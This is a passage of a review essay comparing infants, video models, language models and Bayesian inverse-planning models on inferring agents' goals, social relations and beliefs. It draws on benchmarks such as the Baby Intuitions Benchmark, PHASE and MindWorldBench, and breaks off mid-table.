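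Liu and Spelke reported in 2017 that infants as young as six months expect agents to act efficiently. Later papers give conflicting accounts of what the study found about agents that had previously wasted effort. Gandhi and colleagues (2021) cite it as evidence that infants expect nothing in particular of such an agent. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that infants do expect the agent to move efficiently once a new obstacle appears. The title of the 2017 study, *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, fits the later reading better. If that reading is right, the infants weren't extrapolating from the agent's past behavior, which would have led them to expect more wasted effort.

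All of these displays made sense without words. A camera could have recorded everything the infants saw, although some of what they used to interpret it may have been innate.

### One set of tests for babies and machines

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark turns experiments like these into tests for infants and AI models. Its videos are silent animations, seen from above, in which simple shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid. Each episode shows eight videos that establish how a shape behaves, then one of two endings. The less expected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos, so a model that only matched appearances would tend to choose wrongly.

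| Task | The first eight videos | The less expected ending |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A shape goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place | The objects swap places and the shape goes to the other object |
| Multi-agent | A shape keeps going to the same object | The same shape goes to the other object (a new shape doing so is less surprising) |
| Inaccessible goal | A shape keeps going to the same object | It goes to the other object although it could still reach its usual one |
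| Efficient agent | A shape goes around an obstacle to an object | The obstacle is gone or elsewhere, but the shape takes its old path |
| Inefficient agent | A shape takes the same roundabout paths with nothing in its way | It takes a roundabout path again |
| Instrumental action | A shape uses a key to remove a barrier around an object, then goes to the object | The barrier is out of the way, but the shape still goes to the key |

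Stojnić and colleagues tested infants over Zoom. The parents closed their eyes, and an experimenter who didn't know which video was playing timed how long each baby looked. After a first experiment with 26 infants and two of the tasks, the team preregistered a larger one. It included 58 infants, about eleven months old on average, who completed 288 sessions in total, with 47 to 49 for each task.

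In two of the six tasks, the infants looked longer at the less expected ending, which was the shape going to the other object in the goal-directed task (p = 0.049) and taking an unnecessary detour in the efficient-agent task (p = 0.008). The goal-directed result is barely significant, and it would not be significant after correcting for six tests. But both effects also appeared in the first experiment, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

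The other four tasks gave no clear result. In the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the ending meant to be the expected one, perhaps because it was the only one with a new shape in it. In the inaccessible-goal task, the obstacles had moved between the early videos and the test, so the infants may have taken the new layout for a different place. The key in the instrumental task was unlike any tool they knew, whereas earlier studies in which infants succeeded used familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer.

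The inefficient-agent result is the hardest to interpret. Infants' looking times for the two endings did not differ reliably (p = 0.12), but this result did not differ reliably from the efficient-agent result either. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has wasted effort before. The data are consistent with this, but also with infants having no expectation about whether such an agent will be efficient.

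### Where the first networks failed

Gandhi and colleagues tested three small neural networks on the benchmark, and Stojnić and colleagues later compared networks of the same kinds with the infants. Each network compressed the eight opening videos into one list of numbers describing the shape's behaviour, then combined this with the current frame to make a prediction. Two networks predicted the shape's next movement. One of these processed each moment separately and averaged the results, while the other processed the moments in order. The third network predicted the whole next frame, pixel by pixel.

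The benchmark supplied 28,000 simple training episodes, none with a surprising ending. Some showed a shape travelling to a single object, and others showed a shape choosing between two objects right beside it. None showed a shape travelling across the grid to one of two objects, so the networks had to combine what they had learned about travelling and choosing. An answer counted as correct if the network's largest prediction error was higher for the less expected ending, and guessing would score 50%.

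Researchers later ran two more models on the same tests. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a video to relate to each other. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model that reasons explicitly about goals. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, as Hein and Diepold report it, beside the infants' results.

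| Task | Infants | Movement predictor, averaging | Movement predictor, in order | Frame predictor | Video transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Looked longer | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | Unclear | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | Unclear | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent | Looked longer | 96.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
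| Inefficient agent | Unclear | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action | Unclear | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

In the goal-directed task, the averaging network did much worse than chance because it had learned where the shape went instead of which object it went to. An observer who extrapolated the woman's reach would make the same mistake. The other two early networks scored about 50%. In roughly 70% of trials, they predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it had gone to before.

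The preference for nearer objects also explains the failures in the multi-agent task. The early networks did better when a wall closed off the usual object, but the frame predictor still often predicted that the shape would head for the blocked object. There is less to predict when only one object is reachable, and Stojnić and colleagues point out that a network could score well here just by learning that shapes go to objects and that walls stop them.

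All three were nearly perfect at predicting efficient routes. But the efficient-agent videos contain only one object, so a network could always be right just by finding the shortest open path to it.

The two papers disagree about what the networks predicted for agents that had previously moved inefficiently. Gandhi and colleagues write that the networks predicted efficient movement from every agent, whatever its history. Stojnić and colleagues write that the networks predicted it only from agents that had been efficient. Gandhi and colleagues compared an efficient and an inefficient agent both taking an inefficient route, while Stojnić and colleagues compared an inefficient and a direct route taken by the same inefficient agent. This difference in method alone doesn't reconcile the two accounts.

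The average scores for instrumental action combine very different results from different versions of the task. With no barrier on the screen, the three networks were right about 99% of the time. When a barrier sometimes surrounded the object, and the shape then needed the key, they scored between 47% and 63%. They had mostly learned to predict that the shape would go straight to the object.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how closely each network's pattern of errors matched the infants' looking times across all six tasks. An imaginary model that had the same error on every video matched the infants better than any of the three networks.

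These results show that a small network trained on thousands of cartoons may fail to learn a concept of goals that carries over to new situations, but not what a large model would learn from a million hours of natural video. Two of the three networks predicted movements rather than video, and no text-trained model was tested for comparison. The infants had also spent eleven months watching and handling things before they saw the animated squares.

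### A video transformer that came closer

Hein and Diepold's network had about 772,000 parameters, fewer than either of the movement predictors. For each frame, it used the three patches that had changed most since the previous frame. It learned to predict both the next frame and the shape's next position. The position data used in training identified which object on the screen was the agent, a label that natural footage doesn't have.

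The transformer got 82% of the goal-directed pairs right, while the earlier networks scored at most 48%. On inefficient agents, its answer was wrong by the benchmark's standard, because its errors were slightly larger when a previously inefficient shape took the wasteful route. Hein and Diepold consider this closer to how infants respond, on the view that infants expect all agents to be efficient. In their analysis, the early layers responded differently to efficient and inefficient agents, but the difference had almost disappeared by the later layers.

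To see what the goal-directed score depended on, they removed patches of the earlier videos one at a time. In 53% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames, when the shape reaches its object. The network also did about as well after seeing one earlier video as after seeing eight. It could therefore have succeeded by using the rule that a shape returns to the object it last touched. That rule depends on the object instead of the place, which is an advance on the earlier networks, but it would apply equally well to Woodward's mechanical claw.

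Other errors came from coincidences in the training videos. In those videos, the key always lay right next to the shape, so the shape's first step took it to the key. In 47% of the instrumental tests, the transformer's predicted first step fell at least partly on the key, even when the key was on the far side of the grid. The transformer usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, although nothing had picked it up. It often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end, because the barrier had always gone by that point in the training videos. A network that had learned what the key was for would have kept both in place until the shape used the key. In the multi-agent task, the transformer drew the familiar shape where the input showed the new one in 28% of cases.

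Hein and Diepold also used linear probes to read the positions of the agent, its goal, the key and the lock from the network's activations. They conclude that the network had implicitly learned to track these categories. But the probes decoded positions on the screen, and a network can encode where an object is without representing that any agent wants it.

Li and colleagues gave a similar network a harder test. The network learned only by predicting pixels, with no labels for the agent's position. It trained on the original training videos and twelve other types of video, and scored 74% on the original goal-directed task. In the new test, a shape either started moving by itself or moved only when a spinning object knocked it. Only a shape that moves by itself can have a favourite object. The network scored 41% with the self-moving shape and 54% with the pushed one.

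Learning from frames alone can produce predictions that follow an object when it changes places, which counts against the absolute claim, at least for cartoons. But the network no longer succeeded after a modest change to the test, so it had probably learned something narrower than goal attribution.

### A model that already knows what goals are

The Bayesian model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treats each video as showing an agent that picks a goal and plans a route to it. The model then infers the goal from the route, a method called inverse planning.

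For each agent, the model keeps an estimate of which objects it prefers and how efficiently it moves. Preferences change with each visit the model observes. Suppose, to take simple numbers, that it starts with the equivalent of one imaginary visit to a blue object and one to a red object. After eight real visits to blue, the probability that the agent will choose blue next is

$$\frac{8+1}{8+2} = 0.9.$$

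If the agent then goes to red, the model's estimate that its goal is blue drops from 90% to nearly zero, a shift of 0.9. If a new agent goes to red, the estimate starts at 50% and shifts by only 0.5. If a wall surrounds the blue object, the model removes blue from the options before it predicts anything, so going to red causes no shift. The same calculation handles the goal-directed, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks.

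For the route, the model works out the total cost of reaching the goal after each possible step. Straight steps cost 1 and diagonal steps cost $\sqrt{2}$. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q$ is minus the remaining cost and $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. If one step leads to a route that costs 4 in all and the only alternative leads to one that costs 6, an agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the cheaper route about 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0$, it chooses at random. Watching an agent wander makes the model lower its estimate of $\beta$, so further wandering becomes less surprising.

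The accuracy of this model, between 96% and 99.7%, shows that reasoning about goals and costs is enough to pass the benchmark. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the ideas of goal, preference and cost into the model, so its accuracy doesn't show that anything can learn to reason this way by watching. For the published scores, they also gave the model the exact positions of the objects instead of images, although they report that a version that first worked out the positions from 3D scenes did about as well on a related dataset.

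*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 3D animations, made a similar comparison. It included tests of preferences and efficient routes. It also tested whether a model could infer a hidden wall from an unexplained jump, and whether it could use an agent's effort to judge how much the agent wanted something. People who rated how surprising the videos were chose the right ending 91% of the time. Given the true positions of everything in the scene, a Bayesian planner scored 96% and a neural network 86%.

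The neural network did much worse on unfamiliar types of test. When Shu and colleagues left one type of video at a time out of its training, its average score fell to 63%, while the planner's stayed at 94%. In one type of test, an agent passed through a wall. The network scored 5% on this type when it was left out of training, which means it almost always rated walking through the wall as less surprising than going around it. It had learned that agents take short routes but not that walls stop them.

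### What larger models might learn from watching people

The networks in these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and all were tiny compared with current video models. Nobody appears to have published results for V-JEPA 2 or a similar encoder on either benchmark. Such a test would need some adaptation, because an episode of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark can last two minutes, far longer than the clips V-JEPA 2 was trained on. An encoder trained on natural footage might also fail because it doesn't recognise shapes on a grid as agents. A fairer test would use filmed reaches for objects that change places, with a hand in some clips and a claw in others.

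The nearest existing result for V-JEPA 2 is about predicting actions. Assran and colleagues used Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of head-camera footage of people cooking. A system watches a clip and has to predict the verb and noun, such as "open drawer", that describe the action beginning one second later. The team kept V-JEPA 2 fixed and trained a probe on its outputs using human-written labels.

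The probe scored 39.7 on recall-at-5, which is the percentage of clips in which the right answer was among the probe's five best guesses, calculated for each type of action and then averaged across types. Guessing at random would score close to zero because there are thousands of possible actions. V-JEPA 2 also did better than earlier systems designed for the task.

One would expect this if the model represented the cook's goals, because someone who wants a knife is likely to open the cutlery drawer. But cooking is also full of routines. Someone who has just peeled an onion usually chops it, and someone who has turned on the tap usually washes something. A model could do well by learning which actions tend to follow which, without representing what the cook wanted. It could also recognise an action that had already begun, such as when the cook's hand was an inch from a drawer handle.

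The label "open drawer" also doesn't specify what the person wants from the drawer. V-JEPA 2's published score can't distinguish between predictions based on goals and predictions based on routines. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell some people to fetch keys and others to fetch a pen, film them in the same kitchen and swap the two objects between takes. If the model's predictions followed the objects rather than their usual places, routine would be a much weaker explanation.

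### Subgoals in a model of behaviour

There is better evidence that a model can infer goals from behaviour without being told about them, but it comes from a model that was not trained on video. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on records of an agent moving around a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight cells of different colours. In each task, the agent had to step on certain colours in a fixed order.

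The researchers arranged the eight colours into four pairs. The agent always visited the two colours of a pair one after the other, so each pair formed a subgoal, and each of the sixteen training tasks was a sequence of three subgoals. The agent followed the shortest routes, calculated in advance by a program. The records listed what was in every cell and which way the agent moved, but not rewards, pairs or tasks.

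The model was trained to predict the next move, much as a language model is trained to predict the next word. The training objective also included a small term for predicting the next view of the grid. Training therefore favored learning about subgoals only where this helped the model predict the next move.

Kobayashi and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict the current subgoal from the transformer's activations. Accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% halfway through the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally likely subgoals. The probes also assigned more probability to the right subgoal as the agent kept walking, as you would expect if the model was gathering evidence from the agent's steps.

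An accuracy of 50% is less impressive than it sounds. Each colour belongs to only one pair, so the subgoal is certain once the agent has stepped on the first colour of a pair. An observer who remembered that colour would know the subgoal for about half of the journey without inferring anything from the agent's movement, and would be right well over half the time overall. So the probes missed some of the information in the records, and part of their accuracy may have come from a memory of the last colour rather than an inference about the next one.

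The researchers also tested whether they could steer the model through its activations. They used the correct labels to fit a small adjustment for each subgoal, which they applied to the middle layers. Switching these adjustments on in the right order let the model complete a task of twelve colours, twice as long as any in its training and with subgoals in new orders. This shows that a simple change inside the network can direct its behaviour for many steps. It is weaker evidence that the network was already using the subgoals the probes had found, because the labels were used to fit the adjustments.

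In a further experiment without the labels, a second network learned to adjust the first one's activations. It switched adjustments almost exactly when the agent moved on to a new subgoal. When the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, activating the adjustment that corresponded to "go to blue" raised its success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. The adjustments were clearly somewhat related to destinations, but they didn't control the robot reliably.

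The model learned something about where the agent was going from records that contained no writing and that nobody produced to communicate. This supports the point that behaviour, like text, can teach a model about the aims behind it. But the experiment left out much of what makes video difficult. The model didn't have to find the agent in a picture or work out which movements mattered, since the records listed both. The agent also had only four subgoals and never did anything unrelated to them.

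Worlds this simple could supply the bare written records needed for a fair comparison of video and text. Li and colleagues provide a file with each animation that gives the position of every object in every frame. Researchers could train one model on the animations and another on the files, then give both the swap test.

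## Social interactions: video encoders and language models compared with human judgements

The most direct comparison of video and text so far uses short clips of two people. In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 image, video and language models on the same 250 clips. They measured how well each model's activations predicted people's judgements of the clips.

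Each clip lasts three seconds and shows an everyday scene, most often someone crying, laughing, drumming or brushing. At least ten people rated each clip on each of eight scales: how large the scene is, how far apart the two people are, how much they face each other, whether they are doing something to an object, whether they are acting together, whether they are communicating, and how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) the scene is. Four other people watched the clips in a brain scanner.

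A plain language model can't process video, so the researchers recruited 150 people online to describe the clips in single sentences. They collected at least five captions per clip, ran each through the language model and averaged the activations. For image models, they averaged the activations from seven frames of each clip.

For each model and each rating, the researchers fitted a ridge regression on 200 clips. This finds the weights $w$ that minimise

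$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y$ holds the human ratings, $X$ holds the model's activations, and the second term keeps the weights small. They then used the weights to predict the ratings of the other 50 clips. The score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual ratings.

This is a linear probe, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information. The ratings also cover only what a viewer can tell in three seconds. People would rate a clip of the woman walking to the drawer the same way whether or not she had seen someone move her keys.

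### Which differences were significant

The best single model was an image model on the three spatial ratings and a language model on the other five. The average differences between types of model were less consistent:

| Rating | Best single model | Language models against image models, on average | Language models against video models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene size, distance, facing | Image | No significant difference | No significant difference |
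| Object-directed action, communicating | Language | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Acting together, arousal | Language | Language better | Language better |
| Valence | Language | Language better | No significant difference |

On average, the language models clearly beat the video models on only two of the eight ratings. Individual scores also vary widely. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, scored 0.78 on whether the people faced each other, compared with 0.53 for the language model with the best overall average. On whether the people were acting together, CLIP scored 0.32 and that language model scored 0.58.

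With only 50 test clips, a model's score of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.75. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because all the models were tested on the same clips, but small differences in rank mean little.

Only eight of the models were video models, compared with 348 image models. The video models included SlowFast, from 2018, and TimeSformer, from 2021. Most of the eight had learned to name actions from labelled clips, so their scores are weak evidence about what a model learns by predicting video. The language models included at least one plain next-word predictor, GPT-2, which came seventeenth overall and did better than all eight video models on average.

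### Brain responses favour video models

The scanner data gave a different result. Garcia and colleagues were most interested in the lateral visual stream, a pathway that some neuroscientists think specialises in moving, social scenes. On average, video models predicted brain responses better than image models in areas that respond to motion, bodies and objects, and in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, which responds to social interactions. The difference was not significant in the anterior part of the same sulcus or in early visual cortex.

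Language models did not perform best in any brain region. They were significantly worse than vision models in early visual cortex and in two regions that respond to faces and places. One likely reason is that a caption such as "a man comforts a crying child" includes a judgement about the scene but leaves out most of the movement that the visual system processes.

The advantage of video models was largest for motion. X3D-S, a small video model, scored 0.44 in the motion area, while no image model scored above 0.26 among the thirty models that ranked best overall. All thirty did poorly in the two social regions, scoring below 0.3, and a set of hand-engineered features from an earlier study did about as well in those regions as the best networks.

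Newer video models may do better. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, used brain scans of ten people watching three-second clips to test a video generator that continues a clip. The generator was built on a text-to-video model, but they left the text prompt empty. Its activations while generating the next second of video explained 33% of the explainable variation in the visual cortex, compared with 30% for the text-to-video model's activations while reconstructing the clip people had watched. The two were about equal in early visual areas, and the generator's advantage came from higher areas. This suggests that predicting what comes next makes a model's activations more like the brain's, but the study included no language models and did not focus on social scenes.

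### Which clip is the odd one out?

Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, used the same 250 clips for a different test, and this time included V-JEPA 2. They showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked them to choose the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. From the resulting 49,484 judgements, they calculated how similar participants found each pair of clips, and compared these similarities with those between the models' activations. The score, $R^2$, is the square of the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities.

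| Model | Input | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best caption model (a version of MPNet) | Captions | 0.134 |
| CLIP | Frames | 0.127 |
| Best pretrained video model (X3D-M) | Video | 0.124 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.087 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Video | 0.058 |
| RoBERTa, base version | Captions | 0.026 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned on caption similarities | Video | 0.123 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, fine-tuned on human judgements | Video | 0.165 |
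| V-JEPA 2, fine-tuned on human judgements | Video | 0.172 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.213 |

The noise ceiling estimates how well one half of the human judgements predicts the other. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into two halves, correlated the halves and corrected for the smaller amount of data in each. The ceiling is low partly because there were few test judgements. Only 368 judgements involved three clips from the 50 reserved for testing, so a typical pair of test clips appeared in just one or two of them.

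The best caption model agreed with people on 70.4% of the 368 test judgements and the best video model, X3D-M, on 68.5%, a difference of only seven judgements. Garcia and Isik stress that no pretrained vision model matched the best caption model, but only one of the 22 caption models beat X3D-M.

The gap between the caption model and V-JEPA 2 is larger and more relevant, because V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting video without captions. V-JEPA 2 may still contain the social information, however, because a model can contain a lot of it and score badly if other information determines which clips it represents as similar. RoBERTa, a text model trained to fill in missing words, was among the twenty best models at predicting the ratings in the earlier study but scored lower than every video model in this one, although it was given human captions both times. The regression in the earlier study could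 use whichever parts of the activations were useful, whereas the similarity score counts all of them equally.

The best caption model was also trained further to give similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. The odd-one-out test measures almost exactly that, and neither RoBERTa nor V-JEPA 2 had this extra training.

### Teaching V-JEPA what people find similar

If the problem is how the information is organised, a little extra training might fix it. Garcia and Isik fine-tuned several models on the 200 training clips, changing less than 2% of each model's parameters. The main part of the objective works on one human judgement at a time. If people thought clips $i$ and $j$ belonged together and $k$ was the odd one out, the penalty is

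$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two clips' activations (one minus their cosine similarity). Suppose a clip of a hug is 0.5 away from a clip of a man comforting a child and 0.6 away from a drumming lesson. The order is right, but the difference is less than the required margin of 0.2, so the penalty is 0.1 and training pushes the drumming lesson further away.

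Six times in each pass through the data, the second part takes 24 clips and rewards the model for a high correlation between its distances and the human ones. For V-JEPA 2.1, the first part alone brought the score to 0.158, the second alone to 0.131, and both to 0.165.

The fine-tuned model might have learned only to reproduce the information in a caption. To check this, Garcia and Isik repeated the training of V-JEPA 2.1 using judgements generated from the caption model's similarities instead of human judgements. This language-distillation control scored 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the version trained on human judgements. People's choices must therefore have contained information about the clips that the caption model's similarities did not, and V-JEPA 2.1 could extract it from the video.

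The control also shows that caption similarities and human judgements overlap. V-JEPA 2.1 started at 0.058, and training on caption similarities improved its score by about 60% as much as training on human judgements did. In a separate analysis, the share of variation in human judgements that only the video model explained rose from 0.02 to 0.04, but most of the improvement was in variation that the caption model already explained.

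It is less certain that the fine-tuned video models are better than the caption model. When the researchers resampled the test pairs, the 95% interval for the fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 ran from 0.109 to 0.216, which includes the caption model's 0.134. The comparison is also uneven, because V-JEPA had learned from about 24,000 human judgements and the caption model from none. The experiment does establish that V-JEPA improved a great deal and that the improvement carried over to clips it had not been fine-tuned on. This counts against the absolute claim, at least for the kind of knowledge these judgements reflect.

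### Who understood the scene?

The main objection to both comparisons is that the language models were given captions written by people who had already watched and understood the clips. Garcia and Isik give the example of friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting angrily. The two might look much alike on video, and a video model has to tell them apart from faces and movements. A language model only has to distinguish "fun" from "angrily", so part of the language models' lead comes from the caption writers' understanding of the clips.

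The instructions made this worse because they asked for a description of "the actions and interactions of the people in the video", and the ratings were also about actions and interactions. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the language models. They find it surprising that those models didn't do better, given that captions of people communicating often contain words like "talking".

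Their own experiment with altered captions supports the objection. Shuffling the words of each caption made no significant difference to the predictions for six of the eight ratings, including valence, arousal and communicating, even though a shuffled caption no longer specifies who is comforting whom. Removing the nouns or the verbs, however, lowered most of the scores. This suggests that the language models could predict most ratings from little more than a list of the words the captioner had chosen.

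Captions carry a lot of information about a scene, whether a person or a model reads them. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgements of 100 photographs and of 100 matching captions. Judgements from people who had read only the captions predicted other people's brain responses to the photographs.

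Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used vision-language models to caption 906 photographs. These captions generally predicted brain responses better than a single human caption did, and about as well as an average over five human captions. So the lead of caption models doesn't depend on having a person describe each test item. But vision-language models learn to describe pictures largely from descriptions that people wrote, so their captions still depend indirectly on human descriptions.

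The same problem affects *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*. It reports that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that takes images and text, rated the social features of film scenes much as people did, and agreed with them more on visible features than on abstract ones. No human captioned the scenes for the model, but it had learned from both images and text, so its success can't be attributed to either.

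Adding language does not always help a model's visual encoder. *SocialFusion* (2025) compared visual encoders before and after they were trained as part of a vision-language model. On nearly every task, probes could read social cues from the encoders of three such models better before that training than after it.

### What a fair test would feed each model

An easy first step would be to measure how much the captions contribute without a language model. Researchers could run the same regression on how often each word appears in each caption. If these counts predicted the ratings almost as well as GPT-2 did, the predictive success would come mainly from the words the captioners chose. The shuffling result suggests that this is possible, but a trained model also represents "sobbing" and "weeping" as similar in meaning, while a word count treats them as unrelated.

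A stricter test would give the language model a bare record of what happened, such as "his arm goes around her shoulders and her head drops" instead of "he comforts her". *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found that models may score higher on video questions when the answer options are human-written descriptions instead of pictures. But machine-written descriptions can leave out fine detail that matters, which is why Google's Gemini did worse on another task when GPT-5.4 turned the picture options into captions.

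The cleanest way to compare the models is to record the position of every joint in both bodies at each moment, then show the video encoder this record as moving stick figures and give it to the language model as text. But either model could fail simply because its input is unfamiliar, since joint coordinates are rare in text and stick figures are rare in film.

Researchers could also give video models the benefit of human interpretation by having actors perform written stories. The actors would interpret the stories and make emotions such as fear or affection visible. If video models matched language models on these acted scenes but not on ordinary footage, the difference between the two comparisons would measure how much human interpretation helps.

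### Twelve numbers about two bodies

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) found that the positions of people's joints predict social judgements well. They used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 joints on each person in the same set of clips, and dropped 26 clips in which the software failed. They averaged the positions over each clip and used them to predict five of the ratings, then compared the results with those of 351 image and video models.

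| Rating | Share of vision models that the joint positions beat |
|---|---|
| Facing each other | 99% |
| Acting together physically | 98% |
| Scene size | 93% |
| Communicating | 76% |
| Distance between the people | 74% |

Only the advantage for facing was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Qin and Isik also replaced the full set of joints with just the position of each person's head and the direction it faced, which is six numbers per person and twelve per clip. This changed the average correlation with human ratings by only 0.03. Without depth, the correlation was 0.29 lower than with the full set of joints.

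Adding the twelve numbers to the vision models' activations improved the average prediction of all five ratings, most of all for facing, where the correlation rose by 0.29. So most vision models don't represent where people are and which way they are turned in an easily readable form. This missing information is geometric, and text isn't needed to supply it. Even the network that estimates the joints had this problem. Its internal activations predicted the ratings worse than the average vision model's did, although the joint positions it produced predicted them well.

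The result also shows that these ratings can be predicted well with little information about movement, because averaging over the clip removes nearly all of it. A clip's average head positions can't show whether someone is reaching for the keys or putting them back. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions will require more than these features. The language models' lead on some ratings of this kind is therefore poor evidence that they know more about what people want.

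### Working out goals from a struggle

A harder test is to identify what each of two agents is trying to do. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two simple shapes push objects around a small world with walls. Each shape has one of 36 possible goals, such as moving the blue circle to a particular corner or keeping the other shape away from it. Their relationship may be friendly, neutral or adversarial. People identified the goals correctly 78% of the time and the relationships 89% of the time.

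The researchers built a model called SIMPLE, which extends the inverse planning of the earlier Bayesian models to two agents that can collide, help and obstruct each other. It works in four steps:

1. It proposes a hypothesis $h$ about both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths.
2. A planner and a physics engine simulate how two such agents would move.
3. It compares the simulated positions $\hat{s}^t$ with the observed positions $s^t$, and scores the hypothesis by

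$$P(s^{1:T} \mid h) \propto e^{-\beta \sum_t \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert}.$$

4. It finds a stretch of the animation where the simulation went wrong, proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch, and repeats.

SIMPLE's judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The other models tested all scored below 0.6. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a now outdated vision-language model, and SocialGNN, a network that learns to recognise interactions from examples.

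The clearest failures involved two agents competing for one object. Two people tugging at the same bunch of keys stay close and move together, like two people carrying a sofa. SocialGNN often labelled such struggles as cooperation and got none of the relations right. SIMPLE could rule out cooperation, because two agents who wanted the keys in the same place would move less jerkily. It still identified only 59% of the goals in these scenes, compared with 76% for people, and often labelled an agent who wanted the object as one who only wanted to get in the other's way.

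SIMPLE's success suggests that a model needs to combine what agents want with what their bodies and surroundings allow. But like the earlier Bayesian models, SIMPLE has these ideas built in, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn them from video.

Garcia and Isik tested V-JEPA 2.1 before and after fine-tuning it on clips of real people. Each time, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its activations to label PHASE animations as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Before fine-tuning, the classifier was right 55% of the time, compared with about 40% for always answering "friendly", so the pretrained model held some relevant information, but not much that the classifier could use. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the 83% that the PHASE researchers had earlier reported for both people and SIMPLE. The fine-tuning clips contained no animated shapes,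 so the improvement is some evidence that the model learned something more general than what hugging or drumming looks like.

However, that test covered only the three relations. The models that Ying and colleagues compared with SIMPLE also did much better on relations than on goals, since two shapes that stay apart are probably neutral whatever their goals are. Having the same classifier choose among the 36 goals would better test whether V-JEPA can identify each agent's goal.

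## Beliefs: predicting what a person will do when they are mistaken

When the woman in the keys scene comes home, a viewer can soon tell from her movements that she is looking for something, but not whether she knows that her keys are on the shelf. The footage at that moment looks the same whether or not she saw someone move them there, although the right prediction of what she will do next differs. The evidence about her belief comes earlier in the video, in where she stood and which way she faced when that happened.

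This makes beliefs harder to learn from video than goals. A goal keeps producing evidence, because every step towards an object makes it more likely that the person wants it. A belief like hers may produce no visible evidence until she acts on it, and by then there is little left to predict. If $s$ is the visible scene when she returns, the best prediction of her action $a$ from that scene alone is

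$$p(a \mid s) = p(\text{saw} \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, \text{saw}) + p(\text{missed} \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, \text{missed}).$$

If a model sees only the scene after an object has been moved, it can predict where a person will look for it only from how often people miss such moves. To do better, it needs the earlier footage, from which it must detect whether the person could see the move and retain the object's old location. A model trained on clips of a few seconds rarely has the chance to learn this. Written stories often include the crucial fact in a few words, such as "while she was out".

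### Video generators that are told what someone believes

*MindWorldBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators can show the action that follows from a stated belief. Each generator received a picture and a prompt that described a person's state of mind but named no action. In one example, a man believes an object is in a box that is actually empty, so the correct video shows him opening that box.

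For each case, five experts mapped how the scene and the person's state of mind lead to an action, and two experts reviewed each map. The team kept 372 pictures and 744 prompts from more than 2,000 candidates. The prompts come in pairs that share a picture and differ in one mental state. For example, the person's belief may be true in one prompt and false in the other. Other pairs vary what the person wants or has noticed.

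Eleven generators made clips of five to eight seconds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each clip showed the right action and whether the scene matched the facts (for instance, the box should turn out to be empty). On a sample of 100 videos, its judgments matched those of the majority of ten human experts 92% of the time for the action and 89% for the scene.

| Generator | Right action (%) | Scene true to the facts (%) | Plausibility (1 to 5) |
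|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 4.0 |
| Kling V3 | 47.2 | 66.3 | 4.2 |
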